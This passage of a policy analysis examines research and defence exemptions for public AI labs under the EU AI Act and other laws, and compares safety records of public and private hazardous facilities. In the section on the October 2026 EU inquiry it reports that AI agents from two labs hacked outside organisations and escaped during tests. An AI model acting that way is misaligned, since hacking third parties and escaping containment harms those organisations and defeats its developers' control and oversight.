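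This reading is plausible, but it depends largely on a recital, and Article 2 itself mentions only models "on the market". The memorandum's second argument is that using a model inside one's own organisation could count as placing it on the market. This seems weaker, because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words, as Pistillo acknowledged, and because the act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Commission's guide to product law, non-profit bodies can engage in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. A public institute that publishes a new model every year and supports its users is more likely to meet that test than one that uses a model for its own experiments.

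### What counts as science

Even if the act covers internal use, a public lab could still claim the exemption for science. Pistillo read this exemption narrowly, as covering only a model or system that a lab built specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else. Under the recitals, by contrast, "product-oriented" research is exempt only until the lab puts the result into service.

The act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrowed a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or scale up a factory process is product-oriented. By analogy, scientific research would include training a small model to reproduce a dangerous behaviour in order to study it, or examining a model's internals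 to learn how it works. Improving the training methods for the next commercial model would be product-oriented.

The analogy suggests two tests, scale and purpose, and they conflict for a public lab. A training run on 10,000 chips looks more like a factory than a laboratory bench, but the lab may have no product to develop. Pistillo recognised that scale is a doubtful guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection law defines scientific research without mentioning size.

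Purpose is probably the better test because the exemption mentions purpose and not size. But it doesn't settle whether a public lab is exempt when it uses its model to design a more capable successor. Pistillo suggested that research aimed at improving AI capabilities is product-oriented, which would put such a lab outside the exemption even if it sold neither model. The lab could reply that making a better instrument is an ordinary part of science. Using a model to design its successor might be both the riskiest internal use of AI and the one whose legal status is least clear.

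The exemption is also harder to apply when a lab adapts a company's general-purpose model. The lab may have built its new system only for science, but the company did not build the model that way. The exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo noted that the "or" might exempt the system without exempting the model inside it. The company would then keep its duties for the model, while the lab would have none for the system.

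### How a research exemption can be stretched

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies could comply with the letter of the act while defeating its purpose. It calls conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". Companies have a motive, since one estimate cited in the paper puts compliance costs at up to 17% of an AI project's development costs.

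A company could reorganise work aimed at the market as research, then keep the findings secret or publish them without the code needed to repeat the work. It could use the prestige of a research group to attract scientists away from competitors and patent their results for later use. Or it could let data and models from an exempt project "leak" into its products without checking closely where they came from. A shared laboratory would make this last method easier, because the same researchers may work on both the exempt project and the products, and carry what they learn from one to the other.

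These are predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledged that the act was too new for much evidence to exist. They relied on examples from other fields, of which whaling is the most useful for public labs. The international whaling convention lets a government grant its own nationals permits to kill whales for science, and Japan used this exemption to kill about 330 a year.

Australia eventually took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the permits for Japan's Antarctic whaling programme were not for purposes of scientific research. The court tested Japan's description of the programme by comparing the number of whales killed with the programme's stated aims and limited scientific output. A regulator could test an AI lab in a similar way, by asking why a science project needed a general-purpose model of that size and what it had published. However, the whaling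 programme had been running for about nine years by the time of the judgment.

American patent law has a narrower exemption for experiments, and courts have often refused to apply it. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a university could not rely on its non-profit status to claim the exemption, because research furthers the university's own business of educating students and winning grants. The ruling does not bind European courts, but it shows that a court can treat research as an institution's business even when the institution sells nothing.

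An exemption for public science would also give companies a reason to work through public labs. A company could supply chips and engineers to a national institute, let the institute train a model "for science" and then hire the team. The EU act would apply if the company later marketed the model. That is better than New York's law, which places no duties on the buyer of a finished model. But the EU act would not necessarily cover the methods and data the company took from the project.

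### The dispute over models under test

The limits of the testing exemption became a practical problem in October 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer.

The Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, sent AI companies requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

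Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduced both statements and reported that the Commission compares such a model to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

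Scannell has the stronger argument based on the text. The exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and both phrases describe supplying something for use. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, so it is hard to apply to an accident. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to give the regulator this power, but it doesn't show that the legislature did so.

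The Commission may do better to argue that a company failed in a continuing duty to assess risks, because it would not then have to claim that an escape is a product launch. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter suggested the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies already have models on the European market and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* noted. Under the code, developers should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The companies could still reply that a code cannot extend the act to a model the act exempts.

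Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information and was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither company has been found to have broken the act.

### What this means for a public research lab

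The Commission would find it harder to apply the act to a public lab that has released no models and signed no code than to either company. It could not point to an existing product or promise, so it would have to rely on the weaker argument that a model being tested comes under the act if it escapes. Such a lab could have an accident identical to OpenAI's without having had any duty under the act to assess the risk beforehand or report the accident afterwards. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, but laws on hacking and personal data do not require a plan for containing a model.

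Suppose a national institute in the EU trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Act does not apply while the institute trains the model and tests it in a closed environment. When the institute's biologists start using the model to design proteins, the science exemption might apply, but only if the institute can show that it built the model specifically for science. That would be difficult if it applied for funding by promising a model for the whole economy.

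If the administrators then use the model to draft contracts and screen job applicants, science is no longer the model's sole purpose. On Pistillo's reading, the institute would then have the duties that apply to a model with systemic risk. On the narrower reading, the duties for models still wouldn't apply until the institute released the model, though screening applicants could subject it to separate duties for high-risk systems.

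Next, the defence ministry borrows the model for intelligence work. The act doesn't cover that use, but this doesn't exempt the institute's other uses. Finally, the institute publishes the weights free of charge. If this counts as commercial activity, the duties for systemic risk apply under any interpretation of the act. Open publication would not reduce these duties, because the act's relief for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk, as Yew and colleagues noted.

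The institute can thus gain or lose an exemption several times without changing the model's weights. Whether it must comply depends on what the model is for, and the act makes the institute initially responsible for keeping track of that. An institute that believes it is exempt has little reason to tell the regulator that the model exists.

### The Council of Europe, South Korea and China

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with more members than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty applies primarily to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.

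The treaty also exempts research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption handles an escaped agent better than the EU act does, because it depends on what a test could do to people, not on whether anyone has supplied a product. But the treaty binds governments, which must turn it into domestic rules, and it sets no fines for laboratories.

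South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats state bodies as AI business operators if they do business related to the AI industry. It exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security, within limits set by presidential decree. A state lab that supplied AI services would therefore be covered by default, as in the EU, but one that did only basic research could argue that it was not doing business.

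China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory would come under the measures if it opened a chatbot to the public, but not if only its own staff used a far more capable model. The same exemption applies to private labs, so it does not favour the state.

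The EU act, the Council of Europe's treaty and the Korean act all contain defence exemptions. Many other places have few rules from which a public lab would need an exemption. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction. It also records where a jurisdiction had no rule.

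Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on what it found. Schwab and colleagues also found that most duties fall on those who use or supply AI applications, so a lab that only builds models may have few duties, whether it is public or private.

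The table sets out the exemptions most relevant to a public lab.

| Law | Who or what is exempt | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security | A civilian or law enforcement use |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | Systems and models made and used solely for scientific research | Any other purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research and testing before release or use | Placing on the market, putting into service or real-world testing; escape from a test is disputed |
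| Council of Europe convention | National defence; activities protecting national security; research on systems not yet available | For research, making the system available or testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used only for defence or national security, as set by decree | Any other use |
| China's 2023 interim measures | Organisations that do not offer generative AI to the public | Offering it to the public in mainland China |

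## Are hazardous facilities safer when a government runs them?

An exemption for public labs would be easier to defend if governments ran dangerous facilities more safely than companies do. Governments have run nuclear plants, hospitals and pathogen laboratories for decades, sometimes without the rules or penalties that private operators faced. Researchers have compared public and private facilities under the same laws. The results are mixed, but they give little reason to think public ownership alone makes a facility safe.

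### The argument from incentives

A company that builds something dangerous keeps the profits but may pay for only part of the damage it causes, since it can go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone. It therefore has reason to spend less on safety than the public would want. Competition adds to this incentive, because a company that delays a product for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

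A public lab has no shareholders and may have nothing to sell. An accident would mostly hurt the citizens who own the lab, and they can vote out the politicians in charge of it. The lab's managers have less to gain personally from cutting corners on safety.

Economic theory partly supports the view that hazardous facilities are safer when a government runs them. Sorensen Montoya (2024) explained in *Privatization and Quality* that an unregulated private water company would supply worse water than society would choose, because it doesn't bear the full cost of contagious disease. But the company could also adopt better technology to cut costs, so theory can't settle which kind of owner is safer.

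Public managers face pressure too. Governments compete with each other, and a minister who has promised a result by a deadline may be as impatient as any shareholder. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather, against the advice of engineers at the company that made its boosters. All seven astronauts died, and the presidential commission that investigated partly blamed the flight schedule.

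Public managers can also find it harder to pay for safety. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) pointed out in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that a private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while an agency has to persuade politicians to fund it. They also argued that penalties work less well on agencies, because the public ends up paying the fines and the regulator can rarely threaten to close an essential service.

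An agency that loses to its regulator can also ask politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to finish its Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

### Public and private facilities under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro tested these ideas using two American environmental laws that apply to both public and private facilities. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. About 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals were public. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, of which 89% were public.

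They chose these industries because a public hospital does much the same work as a private one. They adjusted for differences in size, past violations, local income and the state where each facility operated, using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

| Violation | Average for all facilities | Extra at public facilities | Increase relative to the average, as the study calculated it |
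|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules at some point in a year | just over 11% | about 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of clean air rules | just over 5% | about 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 | 29% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the first three were small in absolute terms. In a typical year, 11 of 100 similar power plants and hospitals break clean air rules, and public ownership would raise that number to roughly 12.

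The study's evidence of leniency in penalties is weaker and mostly limited to fines. Public plants and hospitals that broke clean air rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. They were also slightly less likely to face any punishment, and public water utilities were slightly less likely to face formal enforcement, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The study also provides more evidence about local governments than about national ones, because local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and the federal government owned only 15. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air analysis to all the facilities that must report to the federal government, public ownership no longer had a statistically significant effect. They suggested that these facilities were too varied to compare well.

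### Later studies

Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, examined more than two million records of drinking water violations. They agreed with Konisky and Teodoro that public systems commit more health violations, but contradicted them by finding that private systems commit more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro looked only at systems serving at least 10,000 people.

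Fu and colleagues noticed in the records that many private systems never submitted the samples they had missed. They suspected that some private companies skip cheap tests to avoid discovering expensive problems. If so, private systems' better record on contamination is partly a result of less testing. An AI lab could also improve its record by testing its models less.

Sorensen Montoya partly avoided this problem by studying what happened when towns in four states sold their water systems to companies. She compared them with similar systems that stayed public, using contaminant measurements as well as violations. After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4 relative to the comparison group, and an index of the most immediately dangerous contaminants fell by 30%. Private systems also tended to charge more, which supports the idea that companies can pay for improvements more easily. But these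 companies still had to obey the Safe Drinking Water Act, and state regulators controlled their prices, so the study doesn't show what an unregulated company would do.

The most important challenge to Konisky and Teodoro comes from research on how facilities respond to punishment. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises work by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson on 2,515 large facilities that needed wastewater discharge permits in six states. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators punished them, but there was no significant effect on private facilities.

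They also found that compliance varied by type of public facility. Municipal sewage works broke discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but they were better at reporting and faced enforcement more often. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones. A sewage works can't refuse a town's sewage, so some of its violations may have little to do with its managers' conduct.

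Raw totals can mislead for a similar reason. Davies and Probst reported in *Regulating Government* that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act. But public bodies owned 71% of the facilities in Earnhart and Jacobson's sample, so a two-thirds share wouldn't necessarily mean they behave worse.

Nuclear power provides a more direct test of the profit motive. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that competed in open markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved instead. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement,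 which disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009.

Most of the sellers were private companies too, so the studies don't compare public and private ownership. But neither study found that a stronger profit motive made reactors more dangerous. An unplanned shutdown immediately costs a power company money, so it has a selfish reason to run its reactors carefully. An AI company may not lose anything when its model behaves dangerously in a test.

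These studies don't support exempting public facilities. If Earnhart and Jacobson are right that enforcement works on public bodies, an exemption would remove a useful tool. If public bodies comply less to begin with, as Konisky and Teodoro argue, regulators need to enforce the rules better. Konisky said privatisation could be one solution but not the only one, and Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) listed stronger incentives and practical help among the others.

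### American nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy is the best-known example of a government body that regulates itself. It and its predecessors have had the legal power to regulate nuclear and worker safety at their own sites since 1946, according to a 2002 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nearly all other federal facilities must meet national nuclear and worker safety standards, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003).

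The reason for the exemption was national security. The factories that made plutonium, uranium and bomb parts operated in secret, and by the 1980s they had badly contaminated the land and water around them. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided Rocky Flats, a bomb factory near Denver. The company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

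Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The board has five seats and keeps inspectors at five sites, but it can only advise. The law still describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these facilities (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The board is therefore not an independent overseer, meaning a body outside a lab's chain of command that can inspect the lab and order it to stop.

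States had trouble enforcing their own laws. Ohio sued the Department of Energy over pollution from a uranium-processing plant at Fernald, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* describes. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine the federal government for past violations of hazardous waste and water pollution laws, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity.

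Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act. States can now sue federal sites and collect fines over hazardous waste, according to EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table*. Congress left in place federal sites' immunity from fines for past water pollution.

New Mexico later used its power over hazardous waste. In February 2014 a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos burst at an underground storage site in the state and closed the site for almost three years. New Mexico proposed more than $54 million in penalties, and the Department of Energy settled by agreeing to fund about $74 million of roads and other projects. A fine can matter even when one government pays it to another, because the money comes out of the budget of the agency at fault.

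### The abandoned move to outside regulation

In the 1990s the Department of Energy almost gave up regulating itself. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced in 1993 that it would seek outside regulation of worker safety. Two years later an advisory committee that the department had set up concluded that the contamination and the cost of cleaning it up were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". The committee also found that the department had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. In 1996 the department endorsed a plan to phase out self-regulation over ten years, according to *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Rezendes, 1998).

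A new secretary, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea before asking Congress for a law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, carried out mock regulation at a few sites. The NRC concluded that it could immediately license two of the three sites it reviewed. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, OSHA found 75 violations, 54 of them serious, and calculated that a private employer would have owed $75,000 in fines.

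In February 1999 the next secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan, saying that its costs seemed to outweigh its benefits. *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999) challenged the department's figures. The department had warned that outside regulation might cost up to $75 million extra at the Berkeley laboratory in California. That sum came from a 1992 estimate for dismantling two disused accelerators, which the laboratory had always intended to do. More recent estimates were about half as much, and the NRC had said it would probably let the laboratory delay the work.

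The department's case against outside regulation was stronger for its most dangerous sites. The mock inspections covered no reactors or weapons plants, and Rezendes reported that the department had chosen sites largely because the contractors were willing. Regulating the Berkeley laboratory would have taken about a fifth of one NRC employee's time each year. In 1995, the NRC had estimated that regulating the entire department would require at least 1,100 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year. The trial showed that outside regulation was practical for an ordinary science laboratory, but it couldn't show whether the same was true of a plutonium factory.

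Even so, Congress never transferred regulation of the science laboratories to outside agencies. GAO's *Department of Energy* found in 2002 that the department's position had hardly changed since 1999, although outside regulation would not have required prohibitively expensive upgrades.

### New nuclear safety rules in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Energy, which regulates its own nuclear facilities, now also regulates some reactors built by private companies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to create a programme for testing new commercial reactor designs, aiming to start up three reactors by 4 July 2026. The department's rules had previously covered a small number of experimental reactors on government land. Under the new programme they also cover commercial designs, including several under construction away from the national laboratories, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The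 Nuclear Regulatory Commission would normally regulate such reactors, but it only advises on those in the programme.

This deadline was political rather than commercial, and it changed how the department handled safety. Over the autumn and winter, officials rewrote the internal orders that govern its reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. Brumfiel (2026) found in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the officials had removed more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Seven security documents totaling over 500 pages became one 23-page order. The department published the new orders about a month after Brumfiel revealed them.

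The department could do this because some of its safety rules are federal regulations and others are its own orders. It can change its orders internally, but changing a regulation requires public notice and a chance to comment. When it wanted to relax its worker safety rules, which are regulations, it had to publish a proposal first.

Shorter rules aren't necessarily weaker, but several changes loosened requirements. The old orders banned most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, while in the new ones this is only something companies should avoid. The department also dropped a requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system, and it dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit.

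The last of these changes has serious defenders. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that many people in the industry find the principle too onerous and that it was worth reconsidering. In July 2026, the NRC proposed removing the same wording from its own rules, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026). Unlike the department, the NRC published its change as a proposed rule, so critics could object before it took effect.

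The department was also short of reviewers. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews. Each company had access to a team that reported directly to the energy secretary and was responsible for keeping the company's application moving. A department spokesperson told Brumfiel that it was committed to the highest standards of safety. But the secretary is responsible both for meeting the deadline and for deciding whether the reactors are safe.

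The safety board that advises on weapons sites has almost stopped functioning. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the board lost its three-member quorum in January 2025 and fell to one member that October, when another member's term ended. After a year without a quorum, it could no longer make formal recommendations that the energy secretary must answer. It still had only one member in August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

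The board has also had trouble getting information. Sosson's April 2026 presentation for the department said the department typically sends the board more than 3,000 documents a year, but that count doesn't show whether the board gets the information it needs. That summer, the board's chair told Congress that the department had refused to give the board unredacted reports, schedules showing when highly hazardous work would happen, and access to operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

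The public has also lost influence at Hanford, the former plutonium works in Washington state. Local groups used to choose their own representatives on a citizens' advisory board. The federal government will now choose every member, and the board will no longer advise the state and federal regulators that oversee the cleanup, according to Cary, in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*.

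The checks that Congress and the department added after the scandals of the 1980s have weakened, even though Congress has not repealed them, because the president left seats empty and the department withheld documents. Moving the work to an outside regulator would not remove this risk entirely, since President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in 2025.

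### British hospitals under Crown immunity

In Britain, an Act of Parliament traditionally binds the Crown, meaning the central government, only if the Act says so or clearly implies it. The health authorities that ran National Health Service hospitals counted as part of the Crown, so council inspectors could visit a hospital kitchen if the hospital let them in but could not prosecute the hospital, as they could a restaurant, for breaking food hygiene law.

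The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gave hospitals the same duties as other employers, but inspectors could not prosecute hospitals or issue them with binding orders. A small frontier AI developer in New York is in a similar position, with duties that have no legal means of enforcement.

In August 1984 salmonella spread through Stanley Royd, a large psychiatric hospital in Wakefield. More than 350 patients and about 100 staff fell ill, and 19 patients died. A public inquiry traced the outbreak to cold roast beef that kitchen staff had left unrefrigerated for hours. The following spring, Legionnaires' disease from the cooling system of a new hospital in Stafford killed more than 20 people.

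Parliament passed the National Health Service (Amendment) Act in 1986. From February 1987, health authorities no longer counted as part of the Crown under food and workplace safety law, so inspectors could prosecute them. Another act removed most of their remaining immunity in 1991.

The outbreak showed that hospital kitchens could be unsafe even though hospitals had no shareholders and existed to care for sick people. This is evidence against the idea that hospitals didn't need the threat of prosecution, but it doesn't prove that the threat would have prevented the outbreak, because restaurants can be prosecuted and still cause food poisoning. The reform also showed that a government can prosecute an essential public service without closing it, since hospitals kept feeding their patients under the same hygiene law as everyone else.

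### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

American laboratories that work with anthrax and other especially dangerous pathogens must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. Government laboratories must follow the same rules as university and company laboratories. But the two agencies in charge of the programme, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a branch of the Department of Agriculture, belong to departments that run such laboratories themselves.

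For years the CDC inspected its own laboratories. In 2012 it agreed with the Department of Agriculture that the department would lead those inspections instead. This arrangement was in place in June 2014, when a CDC laboratory in Atlanta tried a new method of killing anthrax bacteria and sent samples that may still have contained live bacteria to colleagues who worked with less protection. Staff discovered the mistake only because they had left test plates in an incubator for an extra week and bacteria had grown on one of them. The CDC gave dozens of employees antibiotics as a precaution, and none became ill.

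Within weeks, the CDC also disclosed that it had accidentally sent a dangerous strain of bird flu to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, and government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom near Washington. The CDC temporarily stopped its high-security laboratories from shipping biological material and later appointed a senior official for laboratory safety.

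A worse failure came to light in 2015. For more than a decade, an army laboratory at Dugway in Utah had been sending out anthrax that it wrongly believed was dead. The samples reached nearly 200 laboratories. Dugway had missed the problem in its own checks every time, but a private company in Maryland noticed bacteria growing in one of the samples.

Congress's auditors concluded in 2017 that the programme was still not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw. An inspector from another agency is better than one from the same agency, but two agencies that inspect each other may both prefer to be lenient. The incidents also show that an annual inspection won't catch a faulty method if the laboratory and the inspector both believe it works. AI developers have the same problem with tests for dangerous behaviour, because a model can pass a test that measures the wrong thing.

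These incidents don't show that public laboratories are less safe than private ones. Universities and companies have accidents with pathogens too, and nobody has published a good comparison of accident rates by type of owner.

### The US Navy's reactors

The strongest example in favor of self-regulation is Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy program responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It sets and enforces its own safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license its reactors, and when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, it excluded the program from the board's oversight.

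The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme reports no reactor accidents in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation since 1955 (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, but investigators did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

Naval Reactors owes much of its record to an unusual structure. It is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it can't blame another organisation for a fault. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most presidents, and reports to senior officials in both departments. An executive order set out these arrangements in 1982, and Congress later made them law. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded the programme and led it for about three decades, personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join.

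The programme also has practical reasons to be careful. The crew lives within metres of the reactor, and a serious accident could lead foreign governments to close their ports to American ships. The programme gets some outside scrutiny too, because it sends new designs to the NRC for review even though it doesn't need a licence.

Secrecy makes some of the Navy's reactor record hard to check, and its internal discipline has sometimes failed. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina, where the practice had gone on for years.

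The Soviet navy shows how little of this success comes from public ownership. It was also state-run and built submarine reactors, but it had several fatal accidents. In 1961 the cooling system failed on the submarine K-19, and eight of the crew died of radiation poisoning within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded while workers were refuelling a submarine near Vladivostok, killing ten people. Soviet commanders had no shareholders, but rivalry with the United States put them under intense pressure to catch up.

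A comparison within one country supports the same point. The Department of Energy's weapons factories and Naval Reactors both did secret military work and regulated themselves. But the factories had to meet production targets and could leave their waste for someone else to clean up, while Naval Reactors remained responsible for whatever it built.

### Applying the record to AI labs

The accidents described here are famous ones, so they can't show how often public facilities fail compared with private ones. They are more useful for showing that a public facility can be dangerous even when the people running it mean well. Private facilities have had disasters too, such as the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Nuclear disasters have happened both at state-owned plants, such as Chernobyl, and at privately owned ones, such as Fukushima. Japan's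 parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima disaster partly on a regulator that had grown too close to the plant's owner.

The statistical studies avoid the problem of picking famous cases, but they measure routine violations of well-understood limits. A regulator knows how much nitrate makes water unsafe and can test for it cheaply. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a frontier model would escape human control or help someone build a weapon. A small difference in missed water samples may also be weak evidence about rare catastrophes, the main concern of New York's and California's laws.

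Naval Reactors is an imperfect guide for a public AI lab because its methods depend on knowing what the machine will do. Its engineers have spent 70 years refining a few types of reactor whose physics they understand well. AI developers release new models every few months and can't predict what each one will be able to do with anything like the same confidence. A thief can also copy an AI model's weights, but not a submarine's reactor.

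A new lab would also need a long time to earn the same trust. Suppose an accident has the same probability, *p*, in every year of operation. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 7,000 reactor-years without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the risk is below about one in 2,300 a year. After five years without an accident at a single AI lab, one can be equally confident only that the risk is below about 45% a year. A new lab's accident-free record is therefore not yet enough evidence to justify an exemption.

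Exempting public labs would also make it harder to learn whether they are safer. Konisky and Teodoro could compare public and private facilities only because both had to report to the same regulator under the same law. If companies have to report their AI accidents and public labs don't, the official record will show accidents only at companies.

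## Do research and safety testing need an exemption?

Universities and public institutes have two other reasons for wanting an exemption, neither of which depends on their being safer than companies. They say that compliance would use up money meant for research that benefits everyone, and that safety researchers have to work with dangerous models. Both arguments are often described as protecting research, but they concern different problems, and a legislature can solve either one separately. It could reduce a climate scientist's paperwork, for example, without letting a tester use a model with its safeguards switched off.

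### The cost to universities

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case for universities in *Fortune* in August 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. She worried more that companies would stop sharing models with universities than that universities would have to comply with the bill. The bill would have made developers responsible for some later misuse of their models and required them to be able to shut the models down. Li expected developers to respond by publishing fewer of the open models that academic researchers depend on.

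An exemption for universities wouldn't have helped with this, because the bill would still have covered the company publishing the model. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but Li's worry about misuse was harder to answer, since a company can't supervise everyone who downloads its model.

The AI Alliance campaigned on similar grounds in 2025 against New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed that June. IBM and Meta launched the alliance in 2023, and its founding members included Cornell and New York University, which both also belong to Empire AI. The alliance objected to the act's ban on deploying any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a standard it considered subjective. It also thought developers of open models couldn't realistically report every unauthorised use of their weights within 72 hours.

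These were reasonable criticisms of the 2025 text. The alliance also claimed that the act was far more onerous than any established framework in the world, which was unreasonable because the EU's duties start at a tenth of the act's computing-power threshold.

The alliance also complained that the act exempted academic research but not company research. It predicted that company labs might leave the state or stop working with its universities. Leaving would have freed a company from the act only for models it never offered to New Yorkers, because the act also applied to models deployed in the state. The alliance said the academic exemption "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose". That is a good argument against exempting universities, and a surprising one from a group that includes universities. Extending the exemption to company research would have made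 the problem worse, since a developer could describe most of its pre-release work as research.

Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, wanted clearer protection for universities that work with companies. In amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, he argued that the academic exemption was too ambiguous to cover such partnerships and that this threatened the Empire AI consortium. The legislature exempted Empire AI by name a few months later, but this did not resolve the ambiguity for other partnerships.

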